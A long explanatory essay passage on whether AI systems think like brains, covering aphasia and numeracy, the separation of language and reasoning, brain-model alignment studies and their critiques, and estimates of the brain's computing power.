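Many people with aphasia do have trouble with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that roughly 30% of stroke survivors have impaired numeracy, and that the worst cases tend to occur with global aphasia, the most severe kind. This is compatible with the results from the three men, because a stroke often damages neighbouring areas together, so two abilities can disappear at once even if neither depends on the other. But if calculation required grammar, nobody could lose grammar and still calculate.

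### The language areas during other tasks

Researchers can use brain imaging to test whether the same separation exists in healthy people. They first find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during reading or listening with activity during a similar task without meaningful language, such as reading made-up words. They then check how strongly those areas respond to other tasks. They locate the areas separately in each person because their position varies and they lie close to regions with different functions. Some older studies found activity in "language regions" during arithmetic, perhaps partly because they defined those regions more loosely.

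Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review this work in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They report that brain scans show little or no response in the language areas during mathematics, formal logic, working-memory tasks, reading computer code and thinking about what other people believe. Two other sets of areas handle much of this processing. The "multiple demand network" responds to many kinds of difficult problem, including mathematics, and the "theory of mind network" responds to reasoning about other people. The scans don't strictly rule out a small contribution from the language areas. The patients are better evidence that the language areas aren't necessary for these tasks, while the scans show that the separation also exists in undamaged brains.

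Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, combined both methods. They scanned 29 healthy adults, according to PsyPost, and found separate brain activity for logic and language. They also found that people with severely impaired language could do well on logical problems.

Language can also be largely intact in people whose thinking is impaired. Fedorenko and colleagues point to Williams syndrome and Down syndrome, in which people have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language. Some people with brain damage speak normally but have difficulty reasoning.

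The evidence about childhood is less clear. Some deaf children spend years with almost no access to language because nobody around them signs. They can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, but some of their reasoning develops late. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately. Jeffrey Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes further and argues that language creates thoughts, but he relies on aesthetics and linguistic theory rather than new evidence about patients.

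### From the brain to AGI

The best-known use of this research against AGI forecasts is Benjamin Riley's essay *Large Language Mistake* in The Verge (2025). His central argument is roughly this:

1. Human thinking is largely independent of human language.
2. Language models are models of language. They learn from text which words are likely to come next.
3. So they learn to imitate the communicative function of language, which is separate from thinking and reasoning.
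4. So making them bigger will not produce general intelligence.

Futurism reported this as the view that language models are "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent". Riley is a little more cautious. He answers "Maybe!" to the objection that computers beat people at chess by a different process, but says there is no obvious reason to expect that training on text will similarly produce general intelligence.

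The first premise is in good shape, at least for adults and for the kinds of thinking that researchers have tested.

The second premise uses "language" in a different sense from the first. When neuroscientists say that the language areas are inactive during arithmetic, they use "language" narrowly, to mean the ability to produce and interpret meaningful strings of words, which excludes digits, logical symbols and computer code. A language model's training text includes all three, so even a model trained only on text learns from a lot of material that the human language areas do not handle. Fedorenko told Nautilus, in *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?*, that newer models no longer just predict the next word in ordinary text, because developers also train them on huge amounts of code, often with other objectives and with human feedback.

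The argument fails at its third step, which doesn't follow from the first two even if we ignore the ambiguity. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "Each of the 17 crates holds 24 eggs, so altogether there are". The next word should be a number, but any number would be grammatical. To predict 408 reliably, the model must have memorised the answer or be able to calculate it. In Marr's terms, next-word prediction specifies the task at the computational level but doesn't specify the algorithm. Training rewards any process that improves prediction, including processes that a human brain would run outside its language areas.

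Fedorenko and colleagues describe language as a powerful way to pass on knowledge, which is another reason to doubt this step. If people write down their methods and conclusions, a system might learn to reason partly from text, even though adults don't need language to reason.

None of this guarantees that a model will learn to calculate. It might memorise common answers and guess the rest, and the earlier experiments on two-digit multiplication suggest that small models do at least some of this. To find out, we have to study the model itself, because brain scans don't show how a model gets its answers.

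Riley has other reasons for the fourth step. People know things that are hard to write down, such as how to ride a bicycle, and he doubts that a system trained on existing data would ever become dissatisfied with it and invent a new scientific framework. These are reasonable concerns, but they don't depend on where the brain processes language. Learning to cycle from a book would be just as hard if language and reasoning used the same neurons. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Joshua Tenenbaum argues more carefully that intelligence involves far more than language. He cites young children and animals, who learn quickly without it, and the uneven successes and failures of AI systems based on language models. This is a reason to doubt that learning patterns in language will be enough, but it doesn't imply that a language model can't reason.

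### Formal and functional competence

Some researchers who study the brain's language areas have drawn a different lesson from the same evidence. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to understand and use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge and an understanding of other people.

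"Altogether there are 408 eggs" and "altogether there are 500 eggs" are equally good English, so formal competence isn't enough to tell which answer is right. "Altogether there is 408 eggs" has the right number but is ungrammatical. Someone with the same injuries as Varley's patients might work out the 408 but be unable to write any of these sentences.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had surprisingly good formal competence but still patchy functional competence. They didn't conclude that functional competence was out of reach. They suggested that a model would need both to use language as people do, and that separate mechanisms for each might have to emerge inside it. Engineers could also connect a language model to other software, such as a calculator.

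Their judgement of what models could do is now out of date. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics on the checklist of human abilities described earlier. Their distinction is still useful because it explains why fluent language is weak evidence of reasoning. We usually find the two together, so a well-written answer makes us think its author has understood the problem. But people can have either one without the other, and Fedorenko gives GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a machine that wrote fluently and reasoned badly.

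This warning applies to judging a model from its prose, and the brain finding establishes little more than that about machines. To find out whether a model reasons, testers have to give it problems it can't solve through fluency or memorisation, or examine what happens inside it.

### Is there a similar division inside models?

Several groups have looked for such a division. They usually search for a circuit, meaning the parts of a network that contribute most to its performance on a given task. They then compare the circuits for different tasks, or disable one and test which abilities get worse.

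Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared the circuits for grammar and arithmetic in five models. They controlled for vocabulary, since two circuits might look different only because one task uses words and the other uses numbers. Vocabulary explained less of the similarity between circuits than whether the tasks were both linguistic or both arithmetical, and similar sentence structure didn't explain it either. This roughly parallels Varley and colleagues' finding that problems with brackets resembled grammar but evidently didn't need the same machinery.

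*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles studying a patient with brain damage. Researchers applied the neuroscientists' method for finding language areas to 18 language models and found units (artificial neurons) that respond selectively to language. Disabling these units harmed performance on language tests far more than disabling random ones. This alone doesn't show whether reasoning survives the damage. But Fedorenko also told Nautilus that her recent work with colleagues has found that models which do well on cognitive tasks seem to develop separate components for language and for different aspects of thought, much as the brain does. Riley writes that nothing is left of a language model if you take away language. This is true in the sense that the model has no other way to receive a question or give an answer, but if Fedorenko is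 right, some of the processing in between relies on parts that don't specialise in language.

Language models also seem to separate recall from reasoning. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that, in models from the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, disabling the circuits for recalling facts reduced factual precision by up to 15% and left reasoning intact. Disabling the reasoning circuits caused a similar drop in multi-step reasoning. The divisions are less clear within language itself. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) found signs that different formal tasks share mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them.

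In the game-playing chip from the previous section, the transistors that only one game needed did nothing specific to that game. Some "language units" may likewise do a more general job that the language tests happened to require. Testing the units on many tasks makes it less likely that researchers will mistake a general function for a language-specific one, but can't rule it out.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models contain only a counterpart of the brain's language areas. They don't establish that the models reason well, since a model could have a separate arithmetic circuit that works badly. A model without such a division might also reason well. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) states that the split between language and thought has critical implications for building robust "human-like" AI. That may be right, but a forecast of human-level performance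 doesn't require the machine to be organised like a brain.

### Length of working and human response times

Researchers can also compare people and models by testing whether the same problems are hard for both, rather than by comparing their circuits. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this with reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of working before answering. They compared the length of a model's working on problems from four domains of reasoning with the time people took to respond.

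The model wrote longer working on the problems within a task that took people longer to answer, and on the kinds of task that people generally found more demanding. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the result to abductive reasoning, in which the solver looks for the best explanation of some facts.

This is better evidence of a shared feature than the response-time result for Centaur, because a reasoning model does more computation when it writes more, whereas Centaur takes no longer over a hard choice than an easy one. But very different processes could still produce the match, because some problems need more steps. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by long multiplication takes four single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. A child and a simple computer program would both take longer over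 the second problem, so their times would correlate.

A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how it reaches an answer. Models sometimes write out steps that they don't use, and they can solve some problems with meaningless filler symbols or hidden computation instead of written reasoning. The length of the written reasoning may therefore be a fair measure of how much computing a model does but reveal little about what it computes.

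A sharper test would use problems that take more work with some procedures than with others. Many people find 25 × 24 easier than 17 × 24 because they can take a quarter of 2,400, but a program that does long multiplication needs four single-digit products for each. If a model's working also got shorter on problems with a human shortcut, that would be some evidence that it was using the shortcut. If it didn't, the model's reasoning would be less human-like, though it could still get every answer right.

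## Similarity between artificial networks and brain activity

Neuroscientists also compare the internal activity of artificial networks with recordings from people's brains, and one well-known study reported an almost perfect match. Researchers call such a match brain-model alignment, which is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of making AI systems do what people want. According to the LessWrong post *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, some researchers have championed such results as evidence that networks are converging on the brain's representations and algorithms.

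### Encoding models and noise ceilings

Researchers give people and a network the same sentences or images, then record the people's brain activity and the activity of the network's units. They often measure brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. They then fit an encoding model, which predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the units' activities. For example, if there are two units with weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and a new sentence gives them activities of 2 and 1, the predicted response is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1.

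Artificial networks have so many units that some weighted sum of their activity will fit almost any brain recording. GPT2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,600 units in each layer, while the two experiments in one popular brain data set used only 384 and 243 sentences. Researchers therefore fit the weights on some of the sentences, predict the brain's responses to the rest, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.

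Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. Researchers estimate the highest correlation the data allow, called the noise ceiling, from how consistent the recordings are with one another. They then divide the network's correlation by the noise ceiling to get its score. If the correlation is 0.32 and the ceiling is 0.40, the score is 80%.

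This result can sound better than it is. Squaring the correlation, as with the loadings on g, shows that this network explains about 10% of the variation in the recordings, which is 64% of the most that any model could explain (16%).

### An almost perfect score

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 language models on three data sets. In the first, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. In the second, electrodes recorded brain activity while people read sentences one word at a time. In the third, people in a scanner listened to stories about five minutes long. The analysis covered only areas that respond to language.

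GPT2-XL did best overall, scoring close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the single sentences but only 32% on the stories. Earlier models had typically scored 30% to 50%. The ceilings were low, at 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively, so a perfect score on the passages meant explaining about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44 across models. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such link. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. They were surprised that GPT2-XL scored about 51% on average with random weights, before any training. They suggested that the design of these networks might already resemble something in the brain.

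### Sentence length and position

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three data sets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found simpler explanations for much of the similarity between the networks and brain activity.

The first problem was that earlier studies had picked the held-out sentences at random. Scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and a test sentence's neighbours were probably among the sentences used for fitting. Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no information about language, only which passage each scan came from and how close together the scans were. On the passages, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. When they held out whole passages instead, so that a test sentence's neighbours were no longer used for fitting, the ranking of GPT2-XL's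 layers largely reversed.

They also worked out why an untrained network matches brain activity so well. They represented each sentence by adding up the network's activity over its words. In an untrained GPT2-XL this activity is slightly positive on average, so longer sentences get larger totals. The network also receives a signal that marks each word's position. Sentence length and word position together accounted for 98% of the untrained network's fit in one experiment and all of it in the other, leaving little or nothing for a brain-like design to explain.

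For the trained network, they added features one kind at a time. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's fit that the simpler features could also account for.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Plus different vectors for different senses of a word | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

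A fixed vector is a list of numbers that stays the same in every context, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". Most of the fit therefore doesn't require understanding words in context. Unlike sentence length, though, word meaning is not a trivial feature. A network and a brain area that both represent word meanings have something in common, although much less than if they understood sentences in the same way.

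The results for the other two data sets were worse. A word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of GPT2-XL's fit to the electrode recordings, and GPT2-XL did no better than chance on the stories.

The same group then tried a wider range of models and methods in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, a 2025 preprint that later appeared in *Nature Communications*. In the journal version, Hadidi and colleagues conclude that random splits contributed to "influential but spurious" findings, but add that many studies in the field avoid these mistakes.

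### What survives

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed the preprint on his website, in *Open reviews* (2025). He calls its methodological criticisms "unequivocally correct" and agrees that in these data sets the link with next-word prediction effectively disappears. But he worries that readers will dismiss the whole field. He checked other studies he knew, and most had kept neighbouring scans together. The three data sets are also small, with 10, 5 and 5 participants, and much of their material is unlike ordinary reading or listening.

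Nastase points to better data in which the link holds. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King (2022) found it in fMRI recordings from about 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth (2024) found it in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories. Feghhi and colleagues had acknowledged that complex models might have a bigger advantage with more data per person.

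The link is probably real, but it doesn't establish that the brain works by predicting words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth suggest instead that learning to predict words may simply be a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including fitting brain data.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) gives this view some support. It reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. However, the model layers that predicted it best were not those expected if prediction or compression of information explained the match. The study concludes that the similarity is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about shared computation.

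*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applies the harshest recent test. It compares language models with demanding controls, such as random features of the same size and the model's own features shifted in time. To count as aligned, a model also had to reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy in specific ways when a supposed mechanism was removed, and come reasonably close to the noise ceiling. None of the 146 candidate results passed. The brain-pattern part of the test can be passed, since recordings from one session passed it when compared with another session in one data set.

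Still, this reanalysis is weaker evidence against similarity than it looks. Only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive raw correlation, whereas other studies routinely find positive correlations. That suggests the language-model features in this reanalysis carried little usable signal. Jia also says the result does not settle whether language models can ever align with brains.

### Vision models that are right for the wrong reasons

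Similar claims about vision are older. Networks trained to classify photographs predict activity in the visual areas of people and monkeys well enough that some researchers call them the best available models of human vision. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object that a good prediction doesn't imply a similar mechanism. They borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one. To discover the difference, you have to interfere with the clocks, for instance by putting them on a rolling ship, where a pendulum clock would go wrong but a digital one wouldn't.

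Marin Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which a small patch of pixels indicated the category, so the network could ignore the objects. They then checked whether pairs of pictures that the network treated as similar also produced similar activity in a visual area of macaque monkeys' brains. For some placements of the patches, this network matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as networks trained on normal photographs did. The placements were contrived, so the experiment shows that a match can be misleading but not how often it is.

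Ordinary photographs pose a similar problem, because objects with different shapes usually have different textures too. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by creating an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. People see a cat, but a standard network gave "elephant" a probability of 64% and did not include "cat" in its top three answers. CORnet-S, a network with one of the best scores for predicting brain activity, also relies mostly on texture, and its mistakes on individual pictures matched people's barely more than expected by chance.

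Bowers and colleagues list many more such failures. People notice when one part of a shape moves from above another part to below it, but networks often don't detect the change, even after training on such relations. People also find it harder to judge whether two short lines are aligned when a square surrounds them, but easier again when the square is part of a row of squares. Standard networks don't show this improvement when the other squares are added.

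Some defenders accept much of this evidence but dispute what to do about it. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, think that better data and learning algorithms can produce networks that reliably model biological vision. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value the networks as a general framework for studying human cognition broadly as well as single psychological effects. That is a fair defence of using networks in research, but it doesn't justify inferring a shared mechanism from a high brain score.

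In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from one model at a time and checked whether the usual fitting method could identify the source. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the judgements. The study used judgements rather than brain recordings, but its fitting method is of the same linear kind used to compare models with brain activity.

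### Convergence without a shared mechanism

A network and a brain can resemble each other because they solve the same problem. For example, a system has to keep track of what words mean to predict them well, and has to tell cats from dogs to recognise cats. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) presents the resemblance as a case of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions.

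Artificial networks inherited no neurons from a common ancestor with us, so they can seem like better evidence than crows, but they are not independent of us either. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and many vision networks learn from labels that people chose. Some of the resemblance may simply come from the training data.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked in language models for something that does the job of the global workspace, the brain's proposed system for sharing information between processes. Their finding goes further than a brain score because they changed what was happening inside a model.

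They started by looking for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activity of one layer would affect the model's chance of producing each word, either immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand text samples so that it reflects the model's general readiness to say a word rather than the word's role in one sentence. For any new text, the lens then lists a few words at each step of processing. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer.

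Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space. They report that a model can describe what the J-space contains, bring concepts into it on request, reason with them and use them in many tasks, while most of the model's processing happens outside it. The J-space also shows structural signs of a workspace, in that it operates only in a middle band of layers, holds a limited amount at once and connects more widely with the rest of the network than other representations do. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but was worse at more complex internal reasoning.

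Gurnee and colleagues selected these representations only because they were easy to put into words, so the other properties could easily have been missing. The suppression experiment is also much better evidence about mechanism than a correlation. However, the comparison is with a theory about the brain, not with brain recordings, and they acknowledge that not everyone accepts the theory.

The researchers don't claim to have found the brain's workspace in a machine. In the theory, separate processors compete to get information into the workspace, which sends it back to them through loops. But a language model has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction. The researchers could not tell whether anything in the model corresponds to "ignition", the sudden, competitive way information is supposed to enter the workspace. They also take no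 position on whether the model has experiences. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its report, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly because of their questions. Their involvement makes the comparison with the theory better informed, but it is not an independent replication.

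The J-space looks like a useful arrangement that brains and language models both converged on. A system that writes an intermediate result once, in a format many of its parts can read, doesn't have to work it out again for each part. Brains and language models could both benefit from this while doing it differently. But we can't infer from the presence of such a workspace how well a system reasons with what is in it.

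### Does greater similarity mean greater ability?

More capable models have often shown activity more similar to the brain's. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, compared 23 language models with fMRI recordings and found more similarity in larger models and in those trained on more text. But size could raise ability and similarity separately, so this doesn't show that either causes the other.

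*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting words. Across more than 200 tasks, these models showed less linguistic competence than closely matched models trained to fit the brain, especially in grammar and meaning. The study concludes that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. But if activity in the language areas reflects what words mean, the easiest way to stop a network from predicting that activity may be to damage its own record of those meanings. The result would then show only that the network needs this information, not that it has to process it as a brain does.

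In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin report that language models partly predict brain activity during deductive reasoning and that adding these brain signals can improve the models. This suggests that brain data may be useful for building better systems, but it doesn't show that how well a model predicts brain activity is a measure of how good the model is.

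A model could match the brain's language areas perfectly and still be nowhere near AGI, because people do most of their reasoning elsewhere in the brain. GPT2-XL is the clearest example. In 2021, it got an almost perfect score for matching activity in these areas on two data sets, yet it belongs to the GPT-2 family, which Fedorenko uses as her example of fluent writing with poor reasoning.

### Does falling similarity indicate a limit?

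Early on, vision networks that classified photographs better also predicted brain activity better. But Linsley and Serre report that as networks become larger and more accurate, their strategies are becoming less like those of humans.

*Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, a journalist's account of a 2025 conference paper by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, reports that the match between language models and the brain's language areas changes considerably during training. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the match follows a model's grasp of linguistic rules more closely than its knowledge and reasoning. They also found that the link between next-word prediction and this match fades once models predict better than people do.

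We should expect this kind of fall in similarity when a system overtakes the people it is compared with. Suppose people label 90 out of 100 photographs correctly and all make the same mistakes on the other 10. A weak network that gets 50 of the 90 right, and agrees with people on nothing else, matches them on 50 photographs. A better network that gets all 90 right and repeats the 10 mistakes matches them on all 100. A perfect network matches them on only 90. Similarity therefore rises with ability up to the human level and then falls, even though the network is still improving.

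At present, more human-like models of vision are often less capable. Some of the psychological models that Bowers and colleagues prefer explain effects that the large networks miss, such as the one with the row of squares, but they typically can't recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

Differences between networks and people can still help predict where networks may fail. A network that relies on texture should do badly when texture is misleading or missing, and many networks do struggle with noisy, distorted or partly hidden objects that people recognise easily. The largest networks have improved on such pictures, but their mistakes still differ from people's.

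## Brain size, energy use and computing power

Size, neuron counts, computing speed and energy use are much easier to compare than the inner activity of brains and networks. People have proposed each as a measure of intelligence, or as a guide to what a machine would need to match humans. They all describe a system's physical parts, so how much we can infer from them about its performance depends on what those parts are doing.

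### Brain volume and IQ

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores.

IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. With a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, and so larger than about 84% of brains, has an expected IQ of 100 + 0.24 × 15 = 103.6. But the IQs of people with brains that size still vary almost as much as those of the general population, with a standard deviation of about 14.6.

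Early estimates were much higher. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students, and the figure fell as samples grew, according to Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*. Reviews that pooled the studies gave estimates from 0.24 to 0.40, so Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis with many different but reasonable choices of studies and methods. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of them were no higher than 0.26. The tests that best measure the g factor gave a correlation of 0.31, against 0.19 for the next best group, which lends some support to the higher estimates.

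Nave and colleagues studied 13,608 British adults and controlled for age, sex, height, social background and other factors. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* gives their correlation between brain size and test scores as 0.19, but mentions doubts about whether the single test they used validly measures reasoning ability. The link with education was weaker. Penn Today reports that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with less than five more months of schooling. Even these small effects may not all come from brain size, since childhood nutrition, for example, could affect both the brain and test scores.

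### Neuron counts across species

Species differ far more in brain size than people do, and a bigger brain doesn't always contain more neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into an even soup of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. She and her colleagues obtained these approximate figures:

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
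|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The macaque's brain is only slightly heavier than the capybara's but has four times as many neurons. Among rodents, species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, which take up much of the extra space. Among primates, neurons stay about the same size, so a bigger brain holds proportionally more of them.

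The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide to cognitive ability, and people have far more of these than elephants do. However, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure. Unless pilot whales are much more intelligent than people have realized, the number of cortical neurons isn't a reliable measure of intelligence either.

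The number of neurons could still matter a lot despite the weak correlation among people. Carlsmith cites figures suggesting that neuron numbers vary by only 10% to 50% within a species, whereas a person has over fifty times as many as a capybara. Similarly, height may be a poor predictor of which professional basketball players score most, because they are nearly all tall, but a team of people of average height would still lose to them. The comparison between species can't show how much of the gap in ability comes from the number of neurons alone, because people and capybaras also differ in many other ways.

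### How much computation is enough?

Computing speed seems more closely related to cognition than brain size does, and it allows a comparison with machines. In his 2020 report, Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He thought it unlikely (less than 10%) that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

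These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, not of the minimum needed. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith imagines someone wondering whether they have enough bricks to build a bridge. If the only existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 must be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to without saying what the comparison is for. Carlsmith avoids calling any figure the computing power of the brain for the same reason.

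He used four methods. The figures are in FLOP/s, except that Moravec counted simpler computer instructions.

| Method | Starting point | Estimate for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Function | Moravec's account of the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Function | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Function | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
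| Physical limits | The energy needed to erase information | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons compared with a computer chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | The same traffic compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets these signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation has three steps.

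1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Neurons fire about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Middling values of 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike give about 10¹⁵.

The low figure of 1 FLOP assumes that a spike just adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The effect actually rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to model this. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for other complications.

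The firing rate matters just as much. Many earlier estimates used about 100 spikes a second, which would raise the result at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith prefers a lower rate, largely because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons averaging just 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The calculation also assumes that idle synapses need no computation. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update could take several FLOP.

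A model must also work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second or more. The cost depends heavily on how much biological detail it includes. Carlsmith gives these rough totals for 10¹¹ neurons:

| Model of a neuron | Cost for one neuron | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
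| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP per millisecond | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks currents through the membrane | 1,200 FLOP per millisecond | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Deep network imitating a detailed simulation | 10 million FLOP per millisecond | 10²¹ FLOP/s |

He thinks that even the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require.

Carlsmith accepts that learning and signals other than spikes, such as chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells, may be essential to what the brain does, but doubts that they would add much to the total computation. Learning mostly changes synapses more slowly than spikes arrive, so a model could update the synapses less often. Most of the other signals are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes. Critics of brain-computer comparisons often point to mechanisms that a simple model omits, but to raise the estimate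 substantially, they would also have to show that those mechanisms take a lot of computation to reproduce.

### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec, a roboticist, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second. He put the brain's volume at 100,000 times the retina's, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

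Moravec compared his estimate of the brain's computing power with that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of a general computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too.

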